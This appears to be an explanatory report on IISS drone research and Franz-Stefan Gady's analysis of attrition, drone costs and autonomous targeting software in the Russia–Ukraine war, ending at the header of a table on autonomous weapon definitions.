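# IISS research on drones and autonomous weapons, and Franz-Stefan Gady's analysis of the war in Ukraine

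## The institute, its researchers and the weapons they study

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) is a research institute in London that has studied military power and armed conflict since 1958. It publishes *The Military Balance*, an annual account of the armed forces of more than 170 countries, and runs the Shangri-La Dialogue, a meeting of defence ministers in Singapore. Its researchers also write about drones, which they call uninhabited aerial vehicles (UAVs). They examine how both sides use them in Ukraine, how far software can take over finding and attacking targets, and how drones might fly alongside crewed aircraft. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst who has also worked as a journalist, took part in that research at IISS and has since written about the war for other organisations too.

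### Funding and programmes

IISS is a registered charity with about 160 employees, some 50 of them in its research programmes. Its annual income, excluding endowments, grew from £17.0 million in 2020 to £26.5 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the institute. The institute's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 September 2024* lists £10.4 million from conferences and lectures, £7.1 million from research, £2.1 million from membership and £1.5 million from publications. Japan's government gave a further £6.0 million that year to endow a fellowship on nuclear arms control.

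British and foreign governments paid £8.2 million towards IISS conferences and £5.8 million towards its research, roughly four-fifths of the income in each case. In a profile on the website of ICCT, a counter-terrorism centre in The Hague, IISS also lists corporate sponsorship, consultancy and private donations as sources of revenue. The trustees make the final decision on donors, and the institute commits itself to independence in its published values. But governments that pay for such research also buy the kinds of weapons it assesses, which is a good reason to check the evidence behind each claim rather than rely on the institute's reputation.

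Future conflict, the subject of Gady's IISS post, falls under one of the institute's thematic programmes, which by early 2020 was called Cyber, Space and Future Conflict. In *The Future of Cyber Warfare*, Stacey (2020) interviewed Greg Austin, one of the programme's senior fellows, about a project to measure states' coercive cyber power. The programme's best-known publication, *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, came out in June 2021. It compared states and drew more than 300 pieces of media coverage. In its *Annual Report* for the year to September 2021, IISS also credited the programme with articles on how the United States, China and Russia build cyber and space operations into their military planning.

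When IISS revised its research structure in 2022, it dropped "Space" from the programme's title, which became Cyber Power and Future Conflict. The *Annual Report* for the year to September 2022 still lists work on space ambitions among the programme's publications, along with studies of cyber operations in the Ukraine war. Since then the programme has held workshops for the heads of cyber agencies and for defence organisations interested in advanced technology. In October 2024 it launched the Cyber Power Matrix, a public database of state-linked cyber and disinformation operations. IISS does not mention drones in its lists of the programme's achievements for 2021, 2022 or 2024. The programme is fairly small, with an income of £766,000 in 2024, about half that of the Defence and Military Analysis Programme, which covers missiles and combat aircraft.

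### Franz-Stefan Gady

Gady came to IISS from policy work and journalism. At the EastWest Institute, a conflict-prevention organisation, he helped found a cybersecurity initiative and facilitate talks between Afghan and Pakistani officials. He was also a senior editor and columnist at *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs. His archive there runs to 178 pages of listings, and many of the articles are short reports on missiles, submarines and cyber espionage. His author page at the magazine lists *Foreign Policy* and *Foreign Affairs* among his other outlets and gives his IISS post as Research Fellow for future conflict.

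The dates of his IISS posts are less clear. He co-wrote an IISS paper in December 2021 and at some point became a Senior Fellow there. On 14 April 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, appointed him an Adjunct Senior Fellow in its Defense Program and described him as a former Senior Fellow of IISS (CNAS, 2023). A year later the European Forum Alpbach, a conference in Austria, listed him as a consulting Senior Fellow at IISS, an adjunct at CNAS, and the founder and chief executive of Gady Consulting. Both descriptions of his IISS role may be right, since IISS employs consulting fellows outside its permanent staff.

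Gady has done field research in Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine, where, according to his CNAS profile, he spent time embedded with Afghan, Kurdish and Ukrainian fighters and with NATO troops. Much of his published work on Ukraine appeared under the name of an organisation other than IISS or under his name alone. In one sense, this includes his *Survival* articles on attrition, because IISS publishes the journal as a platform for debate among many writers, and the articles present his arguments rather than the institute's findings.

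### The main publications

Gady co-wrote *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which reports on a seminar that IISS–Europe, the institute's Berlin office, held on 21–22 June 2021. The paper reviews armed drones in four recent wars, the development programmes of China, Europe, Russia and the United States, and the technical, legal and ethical problems of autonomy. In March 2022 Gady contributed a chapter to *Cyberspace Strategic Outlook 2030*, a volume from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. In it he asked whether linking forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace makes nuclear command systems easier to attack.

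In March 2026 IISS published a strategic dossier, its format for long collective studies, on UAVs in surveillance, deterrence and war. One chapter, *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine*, is the institute's fullest treatment of drone warfare in Ukraine, which is central to Gady's own work. The next, *Uninhabited Middle East*, covers states that build their own drones and states that buy them abroad. Nothing links the dossier to the future-conflict programme in particular.

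The most recent study, *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, appeared in July 2026 and covers drone flights over a dozen NATO members and Ireland. Charlie Edwards, Rex Fox O'Loughlin and Louis Bearn wrote it in partnership with the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation. Edwards is the institute's senior fellow for strategy and national security, according to Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference, and worked in the British government until 2024.

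### Kinds of drone

The word "drone" covers machines that have little in common except that they carry no pilot. The table lists the main kinds and gives costs only to the nearest order of magnitude, because versions and contracts differ widely.

| Kind | Reach | Rough cost | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small surveillance drone | Kilometres to tens of kilometres | Thousands of dollars, sometimes far more | Finding targets and correcting artillery fire |
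| First-person-view (FPV) drone | Often 10 to 20 km, farther with a relay | Hundreds of dollars | Hitting vehicles, positions and soldiers near the front |
| Loitering munition | From under 20 km to hundreds of kilometres | Tens of thousands of dollars and up | Waiting over an area, then diving on a target |
| One-way attack (OWA) UAV | Hundreds of kilometres to more than 1,000 km | Tens of thousands of dollars | Striking fixed targets far behind the front |
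| Medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) UAV | Hundreds of kilometres, a day or more in the air | Millions of dollars | Long surveillance and strikes with missiles or guided bombs |

Even within one row, the differences are large. According to Barrie and colleagues, the Kargu, a Turkish loitering munition, can fly for 15 minutes at up to 72 km/h, so it can travel at most 18 km. The Israeli Harop, in the same category, can fly for nine hours. The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish MALE drone that Azerbaijan used against Armenia in 2020, can fly for 27 hours. Large surveillance aircraft such as the American MQ-4C Triton are at the top of the price range. The United States lost one in April 2026, at a cost of US$238 million according to a commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank in London.

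The radio link often limits a small drone's range before the battery does. A pilot on the ground traditionally needs a direct line of sight to the aircraft, which hills, buildings and the curve of the earth can block. Both armies in Ukraine therefore fly a second drone as a relay. Ukraine has also put Starlink satellite terminals on some heavy multicopters, and IISS notes that the battery then limits their range instead.

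The line between drones and missiles is a matter of convention. Barrie and colleagues preferred the term "direct-attack munition" to "kamikaze UAV" because designers normally intend a UAV to come back. The RUSI commentary draws the same line between drones and loitering munitions, but the 2026 dossier counts one-way attack weapons such as the Shahed-136 as UAVs. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that better guidance and propulsion are making these weapons more like short-range missiles, which complicates efforts to regulate them. The problem already existed in 1979, when the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty treated the BGM-34C, an American remotely piloted aircraft built to carry weapons, as a cruise missile, which helped to end the programme. "Drone" figures from two sources are therefore comparable only if both include one-way weapons or both exclude them.

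### From detection to strike

A drone attack has five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding whether to strike, attacking, and assessing the result. People and software can share the work differently at each step.

Finding targets depends on gathering reports quickly. Ukraine's forces do much of this through Delta, a digital map with secure messaging and live video. It combines drone footage with satellite imagery, information from foreign governments and vetted reports from civilians, and shows enemy and friendly positions in near real time. The software can collect and plot this information without choosing what to attack.

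Identification is harder because it means telling a tank from a tractor, or a soldier from a civilian, often through a poor camera in bad light. A person can do this from the video, and image-recognition software can suggest an answer or, in principle, make the identification itself. Some people claim that the Ukrainian GOGOL-M, a drone that carries FPV drones towards the front, can identify and engage targets by itself, but IISS cautions that confirmed technical details are scarce.

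Legally, the most important step is the decision to strike, when a commander must judge whether the target is legitimate and whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. With Delta, people still make that judgement, but at lower ranks, because junior commanders see the same map as their superiors and can act sooner. A weapon that made the judgement itself would come close to IISS's 2021 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

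An FPV pilot steers the drone by camera until impact and needs the link to hold until then. The link is most likely to fail at the end, when the drone is low, the ground blocks the signal and enemy jammers may be close. Terminal guidance addresses this problem by having software fly the last stretch after a person picks the target. The attack is then partly automatic, so the word "autonomous" is vague unless the writer specifies which step is automated.

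Assessment often needs another camera, because a weapon that destroys itself cannot film its own result. The unit then decides whether to strike again.

Completing the whole sequence of an attack quickly can matter more than automating any one step. In eastern Ukraine after 2014, Russian "volunteers" linked small surveillance drones closely to artillery batteries, sometimes with devastating effect on Ukrainian ground forces. Barrie and colleagues attribute the advantage to the very short time between detecting a target, firing on it and checking the result.

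### The evidence and its limits

Researchers on this subject rely on what officials and operators tell them, visits to the front, and open sources such as video, wreckage and press reports. The 2021 paper began with a seminar and, by its own account, reflects the discussion there. The seminar drew on people who know the programmes, but a reader cannot tell which participant supported a given point or how many disagreed.

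Video is the most plentiful source and probably the most misleading. Units choose what to release, and successful strikes spread much further than misses. Governments also use footage as propaganda, as Azerbaijan did in 2020 when it circulated films of drone strikes to suggest that its victory was inevitable. IISS compares the viral clips from Ukraine with the accounts of FPV operators, who regularly mention low hit rates, small warheads, bad weather and jamming, and who often say that accurate artillery would be faster and cheaper if they had it. These accounts deserve some weight because the operators are playing down their own weapon, but the operators also have a reason to favour artillery, since their army is asking its allies for more shells.

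Loss estimates have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether the money spent on drones would have done more if spent on artillery. The Australian Army Research Centre attributes 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. This is compatible with the operators' complaints, since an army that launches enough drones can cause most of the losses with them even if most miss. The evidence is even thinner for long-range attack drones, where IISS found very little comprehensive, verified public data on what the strikes cost and achieve.

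Wreckage is better evidence because it shows what the maker installed, but it does not always show what a part was for. Investigators have found mobile-phone modems in one-way attack drones, for example, but IISS could not establish whether these are used only for rough positioning or also to transmit video.

Visits to the front let an analyst such as Gady question soldiers directly and see what videos leave out. But a visitor sees only a few units, usually ones the host army is willing to show. New jamming methods and responses to them can also appear within days, so an observation that was accurate in spring may be wrong by autumn.

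The July 2026 study relies instead on a dataset of 144 incidents. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Shadow Fleet's Sky War* (2026), these came from open reporting and the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project, which catalogues political violence worldwide. The study argues that Russia launched and recovered reconnaissance drones from its "shadow fleet", the loosely regulated ships that help it evade sanctions. Part of the evidence is that ships were near places where people reported drones. Proximity can show that a ship had the opportunity to launch a drone, and repeated coincidences are more persuasive, but European waters are crowded and witnesses sometimes mistake ordinary aircraft for drones. A recovered drone or an intercepted control signal would be much stronger proof of who flew a particular mission.

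## How drones changed the front in Ukraine, and what Gady concludes

### Why attackers struggle to gather forces

Drones in Ukraine interfere with every part of an attempt to break through a defended line. An army attempting this usually gathers troops, armour and artillery opposite a short stretch of the line. It needs to outnumber the defenders there and have reserves close behind to widen the gap before the other side can close it.

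Attacking vehicles have to assemble well behind the front, and surveillance drones are likely to spot them at the assembly area or on the roads leading there. The defender's artillery crews and drone pilots can learn of them within minutes, sometimes seconds, and open fire while the attackers are still gathering. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that forces trying to mass usually take losses before they meet any enemy ground troops.

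Attackers can spread out to make themselves harder to find, but then they arrive a few at a time. A handful of soldiers may take a trench, yet they are too few to push on, and their reinforcements and ammunition have to cross the same watched ground. Strike drones make that crossing more dangerous. A commander short of shells might let a single motorcycle pass, but would be more willing to attack it with a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. While the attackers wait for reinforcements, the defender also has time to bring up reserves.

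Analysts call a front watched this closely a "transparent battlefield". According to IISS, Russian forces have responded by replacing massed armour with small infantry groups and motorcycle raids. They have also fielded "turtle tanks", which have heavy added protection against drones. These changes have not restored large-scale movement.

### Attrition before manoeuvre

Gady's account of the war starts with losses rather than drones. He and Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military at the Carnegie Endowment, set it out in the April–May 2023 issue of *Survival*, the IISS journal. They used "attrition" to mean slowly and steadily wearing an opponent down by inflicting much heavier losses than one's own side suffers, until the opponent's will breaks. Manoeuvre relies more on movement and on gaining a better position. Most large conventional wars involve both, but they argued that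 in Ukraine manoeuvre succeeded when prolonged attrition had first made it easy.

Their main example was Kharkiv, where Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in under ten days in September 2022. Many analysts credited HIMARS, American rocket launchers that had reportedly hit more than 400 targets behind the Russian front in the preceding three months. Gady and Kofman thought Russia's shortage of soldiers mattered more. Months of fighting had left some units around Izyum at a quarter of their strength, with hardly any reserves to fill a gap. Russian forces could watch the Ukrainian build-up in July and August, yet Russia still sent some of its best troops south, where it expected the main attack, and had too few around Kharkiv to stop the attack there.

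Ukraine's advance in Kherson was much slower. Russian troops there were more densely deployed and included elite airborne units, and the first Ukrainian attack stalled with significant casualties. HIMARS strikes had reduced Russian supply routes to one bridge and a network of ferries. Even so, 30,000 to 40,000 Russian soldiers later withdrew in good order with their serviceable equipment.

The two cases support the claim that a depleted, thinly held front makes a rapid advance possible, but they don't prove that attrition alone is enough to produce one. Kharkiv also depended on a Ukrainian feint and on a Russian decision about where to send troops. A different decision might have led to a slow advance like the one in Kherson.

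Gady and Kofman expected further Ukrainian gains to be small and come with heavy losses unless Russia wasted its strength in its own offensives. The counter-offensive of summer 2023 matched this expectation. *Making Attrition Work* (Gady and Kofman, 2024), their second *Survival* article, considers what Ukraine should do next. IISS's *Survival 66.1 (February–March 2024)* describes the article as a warning about applying a Western, manoeuvre-oriented approach to this war. Western doctrine since the 1990s has assumed control of the air, which neither side in Ukraine had.

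Gady and Kofman recommended defence in depth, meaning successive lines of positions, so that an attacker who gets through the first still faces others. They argued that this would reduce Ukraine's losses and its need for ammunition, and so help it rebuild an advantage. Ammunition was already a weak point in early 2023, when they estimated that Ukraine needed about 90,000 artillery shells a month, more than its foreign suppliers were producing.

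Russia ran into similar limits when it attacked. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Kofman found that Russian forces had become better at linking reconnaissance with artillery and electronic warfare by late 2023. But they still attacked mostly in small units, or in mechanised assaults that failed to break through and led to heavy losses. He blamed this on persistent problems with the quality of the force, and found that assaults on prepared defences led to grinding battles.

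### How far drones make the front transparent

By the end of 2023, some analysts were instead attributing the failed counter-offensive to constant surveillance, which they thought had changed war itself. Gady discussed this explanation in *How an Army of Drones Changed the Battlefield in Ukraine* (2023), published in *Foreign Policy* that December. He first listed more ordinary causes: layered Russian defences, Russia's willingness to accept heavy losses, fierce local counter-attacks, poorly coordinated Ukrainian assaults, and delays and limits in Western deliveries. The view that drones had made successful attacks almost impossible "needs to be qualified", he wrote.

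The Conflict Intelligence Team, which tracks the war through open sources, summarised his reasons in its *Sitrep for Dec. 6-8, 2023*. Most Ukrainian attacks took place before dawn or late in the evening, because few drones carried night-vision or thermal cameras. Wind and rain grounded many drones, and dense fog could remove the threat altogether. Drones can also fly farther when launched from high ground.

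Attackers used small forces to exploit these gaps. A typical Ukrainian assault group had 10 to 16 soldiers. Two or three armoured vehicles, supported by at least two tanks, dropped them at a Russian trench. If they took the trench at dawn, they had to hold it until night, when they could move again or receive reinforcements.

This is good evidence that limited attacks remained possible. An army can take a trench in an hour of fog, but to break through a front it has to keep large forces supplied and moving for days, in all weathers. The Conflict Intelligence Team also reported in the same bulletin that the number of Russian drones with night vision and thermal imaging was growing, so some of the gaps were narrowing.

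IISS's 2026 dossier cites Gady's article for the argument that forces can hardly gather unseen near a heavily defended front. Gady described that argument in order to qualify it, and later accounts can easily leave the qualification out.

### The dispute over the static front

The IISS dossier presents two views of the static front without choosing between them. Some observers hold that cheap surveillance and strike drones were central to turning the conflict into a static war of attrition. Others compare the front with the early part of the First World War, when firepower favoured the defender and armies did not yet have many tanks.

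Zagorodnyuk argues more broadly that drones are bringing about a "revolution in military affairs", a change in which new technology leads to new ways of fighting and forces armies to reorganise. He judges this by whether established methods still produce the results commanders expect, and he thinks large-scale ground manoeuvre no longer does wherever drones are plentiful. He accepts that Ukraine began using drones because it lacked a modern air force, but rejects the idea that this is the only reason it uses them now. He also acknowledges that the defender's present advantage may not last.

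The first argument for the opposing view is that, according to IISS, the use of small drones grew rapidly only after both sides had fortified their lines, so drones may have reinforced a stalemate that already existed. Other accounts fit this order of events. In spring 2023, Gady and Kofman were already describing an attritional war fought mainly with artillery. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and a co-author date the arrival of FPV drones as an important weapon to that summer. In *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, Schmidt (2025) discloses that he invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, so he has little reason to play down the drones' early influence.

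Strike drones arrived too late to have caused the original stalemate, but surveillance drones may have helped to halt the earlier offensives, since both armies were using them to direct artillery well before 2023. Even if mines and trenches first stopped the armies, drones may later have made it much harder for them to advance again.

Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is the main counter-example. IISS takes it as evidence that careful planning can still make surprise and momentum possible despite heavy drone use, and sees Russia's reconquest of the area as further support. But the later fighting also shows how much damage drones can do to a force once it has stopped advancing. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that Russian drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, helped make the Ukrainian position unsustainable.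 Ukraine withdrew in March 2025, after seven months.

Kursk was also like Kharkiv in that the attackers struck where there were few defenders. It is therefore weak evidence about assaults on fortified, fully manned lines, which make up most of the front. The Ukrainians attacked such lines in their 2023 counter-offensive, but they faced minefields, trenches, artillery and drones all at once, and the effects of each are hard to separate.

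Some people partly blame the stalemate on military culture. They argue that both armies inherited rigid Soviet habits, although Ukraine has moved further away from them, and that NATO forces emphasise mobility more and might use drones differently. Gady and Kofman accepted that better training in combining infantry, armour and artillery would help Ukraine. But they also warned about importing Western doctrine, which counts against the idea that NATO's methods would have broken the stalemate. No NATO army has tried those methods against defences like these.

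IISS's evidence for this side of the dispute is thin in places. The dossier cites one interview with a Ukrainian official for the point about Kursk, one interview with a volunteer drone operator for the point about culture, and one article by Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, for FPV operators' complaints about their own weapon.

### What a successful FPV strike costs

Jajcay served for six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept his own statistics. As Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports, a sortie used about $500 of materiel, and 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target with a warhead that exploded. The average cost of a hit is the cost of a sortie divided by the hit rate:

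$500 ÷ 0.43 ≈ $1,160

He also gives a lower success rate of 20 to 30 per cent, but this includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Those missions did not use up a drone, so dividing $500 by the lower rate would overstate the cost.

The $1,160 is very little compared with the price of a tank worth millions of dollars, but Jajcay compares it with the cost of mortar shells, which are less than $100 each. He gives no hit rate for mortars, so the comparison is incomplete. On his figures, the mortar is cheaper if it needs fewer than about a dozen shells to achieve the same result. That seems achievable against a trench or a stationary vehicle, but less so against a moving target.

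The calculation excludes the crew's wages and training, the surveillance drones that find and follow the target, and any loss on the quarter of FPV drones that could not take off because of faults. It also treats every hit as equally useful. Jajcay found that most of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already struck successfully. Fewer than one in ten sorties did something only an FPV drone could do, which puts the cost of each such strike at more than $5,000.

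However, a mortar is cheap only if the army has enough shells, and its crew has to work within a few kilometres of the enemy. For an army short of ammunition or soldiers, paying more for a drone may make sense.

One team's results may not be typical either. Enemy jamming brought down its drones on 31 per cent of sorties, and a unit in a quieter sector might do much better. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming, but in 2025 one with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled model. Cable has since become much more expensive. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) puts a 50-kilometre spool at about $2,500, up from $300, while an ordinary FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

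Jajcay advised NATO armies to invest in mortars and better loitering munitions instead. His figures support this advice for the many targets that either weapon could hit, but they don't show how many drones an army needs when its enemy has millions.

### Drones' share of the losses

Estimates of the share of casualties that drones cause have risen. In mid-2025, Jajcay thought a common figure of 60 to 70 per cent was probably about right. That August, Schmidt and his co-author credited Ukrainian drones with 80 per cent of Russian casualties and 90 per cent of destroyed Russian armour. The Kyiv Independent also gives about 80 per cent for 2026. Zagorodnyuk puts the share above 80 per cent and attributes it to units with only 20 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel.

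Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, so shares this high are plausible even with many misses. But the estimates probably overstate drones' share somewhat. Ukraine runs a scheme called ePoints, in which units submit video of their kills and receive points to spend on more drones. Because drones film their own attacks, unlike mortars, a drone unit may well get the credit for hitting a vehicle that a mortar had already disabled. Jajcay's experience suggests that such second strikes are common.

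Even a somewhat lower share would make one part of the 2023 analysis out of date. Gady and Kofman wrote that Ukraine's preferred way of war centred on artillery, and drones have since taken over much of artillery's work. But their argument does not depend on which weapon inflicts the losses.

Other weapons still affect the outcome. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *'The key to success is in the sky'* (2025) named the glide bombs that Russian aircraft were dropping by the hundreds each week as one of the biggest factors in Ukraine's ability to hold its line.

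### Gady's conclusions and the fighting of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Gady returned to the subject in *Foreign Policy* with *The Air Battle that Could Decide the Russia–Ukraine War*. According to a summary on Ground News, a news aggregator, he saw Ukraine's army under pressure from drones after a visit to the front, but did not expect the front to collapse. National Security Journal's *Drones Could Decide Ukraine's Fate* was more pessimistic, warning that Ukraine's advantage was fading quickly and that Russian control of the air close to the ground could decide the war.

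Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had closed the gap in drones for a while in 2025, and that this partly explained its advances that year. Around the city of Pokrovsk, Russian forces attacked the drone capability that Ukraine used to make up for its shortage of soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front, concluded that these attacks made faster Russian advances possible. Both assessments suggest that drones had a substantial influence on movement.

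Yet the front held, as Gady had expected, and by mid-2026 the balance had shifted back toward Ukraine. In June, the analysis website Re: Russia judged that Russia was losing its advantage in the lower airspace and was in its worst position since autumn 2022. Lee attributed the shift to better Ukrainian tactics and Russia's loss of access to Starlink.

Russia's advance slowed sharply. In April 2026 Russia took 141 square kilometres, according to the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState, while Ukraine's defence ministry counted 35,203 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, or about 250 per square kilometre. For June, Ukraine put Russian casualties at almost 40,000, or about 1,300 per square kilometre. *Ukraine's war against Russia is now a battle in the sky*, in The New York Times, cites a calculation by the Institute for the Study of War that this was 19 times the rate of a year earlier.

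One of the combatants supplied the casualty counts, and the two groups measure territory differently, so the April and June ratios are not strictly comparable. Most of the increase in the ratio comes from Russia gaining less land rather than losing more soldiers. Between April and June the monthly casualty figure rose by about 14 per cent, while the June ratio implies that Russia gained only about 31 square kilometres. The figures are better evidence that Russian attacks had stalled than that Ukraine was killing many more soldiers.

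Ukraine has made attrition its declared strategy. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, set targets of 200 Russian soldiers killed for each square kilometre taken and at least 50,000 eliminated each month. In RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026), Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin argue that this strategy is winning the war. The April and June totals were well below 50,000, but the Kyiv Independent reports that Russia was already losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them. If that continues, it would deplete the Russian front in the way Gady and Kofman thought was necessary for Ukraine's success at Kharkiv.

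Ukraine's attacks on supply lines may add to the effect, because each time Russia moves its depots back, its troops become harder to supply. In 2022 Russia moved its depots out of HIMARS range. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that drone strikes had since pushed depots and command posts back again, from 60–80 kilometres behind the front to 100–120, and in some cases farther.

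It is less certain whether attrition will end the war. Gentile and Radin estimate that more than 300 Russian soldiers are dying every day, but acknowledge that these deaths have produced little effective opposition in Russia. By mid-2026, Ukraine had not turned Russia's losses into a breakthrough on the scale of Kharkiv.

RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces have begun to develop new ways of attacking with infantry, armour and drones together. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst credits Ukraine's better position in 2026 partly to improved drone use, but much more to the closer integration of drones with infantry and artillery. This assessment is closer to Gady's view than to the idea that drones alone decide the war.

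## Software that finds and attacks targets, and human control over it

Ukraine's drone campaign improved in 2026 partly because of software that keeps a drone on target after its radio link fails. Journalists often call such weapons "AI drones" or "autonomous drones", but those terms are used for three software functions that leave people with very different amounts of control.

In target detection, software marks possible targets in video, and a person decides what they are and whether to strike. A false alarm only wastes that person's time unless they believe it. In terminal guidance, which takes over after a pilot has picked the target, the software has to track a shape in the picture but doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a bus. In target selection, the software searches an area and chooses what to attack, so nobody checks the particular target before the weapon hits it.

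Detection and selection can use the same image-recognition software. They differ in whether the weapon has to wait for a person's approval, which a video of the strike rarely shows.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A person can only approve a target that appears on the screen, so target detection depends on a working video link. IISS says Ukraine is now arguably the most heavily contested electromagnetic environment in the world. Both armies use fixed sites, vehicles, aircraft and portable sets to jam the links between pilots and drones. Satellite navigation is also often unavailable near the front. The two sides' drones often use overlapping frequencies, so a unit that jams enemy drones may also bring down drones from its own side.

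Terminal guidance shortens the part of the flight that needs a link. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers the war up to about the end of 2024. The paper reports that software could lock on to a target from about 1 kilometre away in combat, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions, up from 300 metres.

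This only helps if the link survives until the drone is that close. If jamming cuts it earlier, the pilot cannot choose a target. The army can then restore the link with a relay drone or a fibre-optic cable, or let software choose the target. Cable keeps a person in control but adds weight and limits range. Letting software choose becomes more attractive the farther out the jamming reaches, especially for drones that fly deep behind the front.

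A shortage of soldiers also pushes Ukraine toward autonomous drones. Its forces want to take people out of direct combat, and training on a drone with autonomous features can take as little as half an hour, according to CSIS.

### Evidence from the war

The best-known Ukrainian example of target detection software is Delta, the digital map that both commanders and junior officers use. In May 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry presented it in London together with Avengers, a system for recognising equipment. IISS cites the announcement, which was headlined with the claim that the software detected enemy equipment in two seconds. That figure comes from the system's owner and measures only speed, not how often the software misses a vehicle or marks a civilian one. Such errors matter more if a tired operator comes to accept whatever the software marks.

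The evidence is much stronger for terminal guidance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV drones began to receive AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that strike supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, calls these longer-range weapons "semi-autonomous" and argues that they have begun to shift the initiative towards Ukraine.

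Russia has adopted the same idea in the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found that every mass-produced version has basic AI functions. An operator locks the drone on to a target, and the software then follows it as a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying what it is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet.

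It is less certain how much terminal guidance improves results. The people CSIS interviewed put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Some of them sell the software, and they counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. Jajcay's records allow a rough check. His team hit its target on 43 per cent of sorties and lost drones to jamming on 31 per cent, so even if software had saved every jammed drone, the rate would have risen to 74 per cent at most. The higher figure is therefore possible, but it is close to the most his team could have achieved by solving jamming alone. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's claim in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that such technology can make a side "10,000 times more effective" is a sales pitch rather than a measurement, as his companies make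 an AI-powered drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use.

Claims about target selection need more caution. Some people say the GOGOL-M, a Ukrainian carrier drone, chooses its own targets, but IISS's only reference for the drone is a *Forbes* article from May 2025. Footage of a strike can also mislead. Russian reports said an upgraded Lancet had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering.

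The strongest case is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in examples intercepted in June and July 2025, but no modem or other external link in those from October and November. Nobody can send new orders to a drone without a link, so either its software chooses the target or it flies to a place that someone set before launch. The V2U carries image-recognition software, which would be of little use for reaching a fixed point. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, which seems a fair conclusion from the wreckage.

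The study's main combat example is weaker. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Observers on the ground could see the drones circling, but could not know their planned route or why they left it. V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been in contact with the drones in May.

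Evidence from late 2026 points to greater autonomy but does not establish how much. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She does not say that the drones used that day were among these designs, and "autonomous guidance" may refer only to navigation.

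### Signs of swarming

In a true swarm, drones share information and adjust to one another without a person directing each one. The V2Us in the May 2025 incident had brightly coloured wing markings, which may have let each drone's camera recognise the others. IISS suggests that this could have allowed rudimentary coordination or only helped prevent collisions. CSIS goes further and describes groups of six or seven that take evasive action when one is shot down and then regroup, but it acknowledges that its explanation of the markings is an inference.

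Investigators have also found modems in Russia's Geran-2 attack drones and Gerbera decoys that could relay messages between aircraft. Such a network might only extend the range at which an operator can control the drones. Ukrainian officials told IISS that autonomous swarms were unlikely to appear soon. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that it has fielded one. Coordinated flight by a few drones looks plausible on this evidence, but a large swarm that divides up targets autonomously remains unproven.

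### The 2021 definition of an autonomous weapon

Whether the V2U is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) depends on the definition. Barrie and colleagues set three main conditions for their paper. The weapon must carry out its mission in a complex environment with no human support or intervention after deployment, guided only by high-level orders given beforehand. It must be able to find and categorise legitimate targets, and it must be able to abort an attack, for example if civilian casualties would be disproportionate to the military advantage.

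| Weapon | No human intervention after deployment | Finds and categorises legitimate targets | Can abort a disproportionate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
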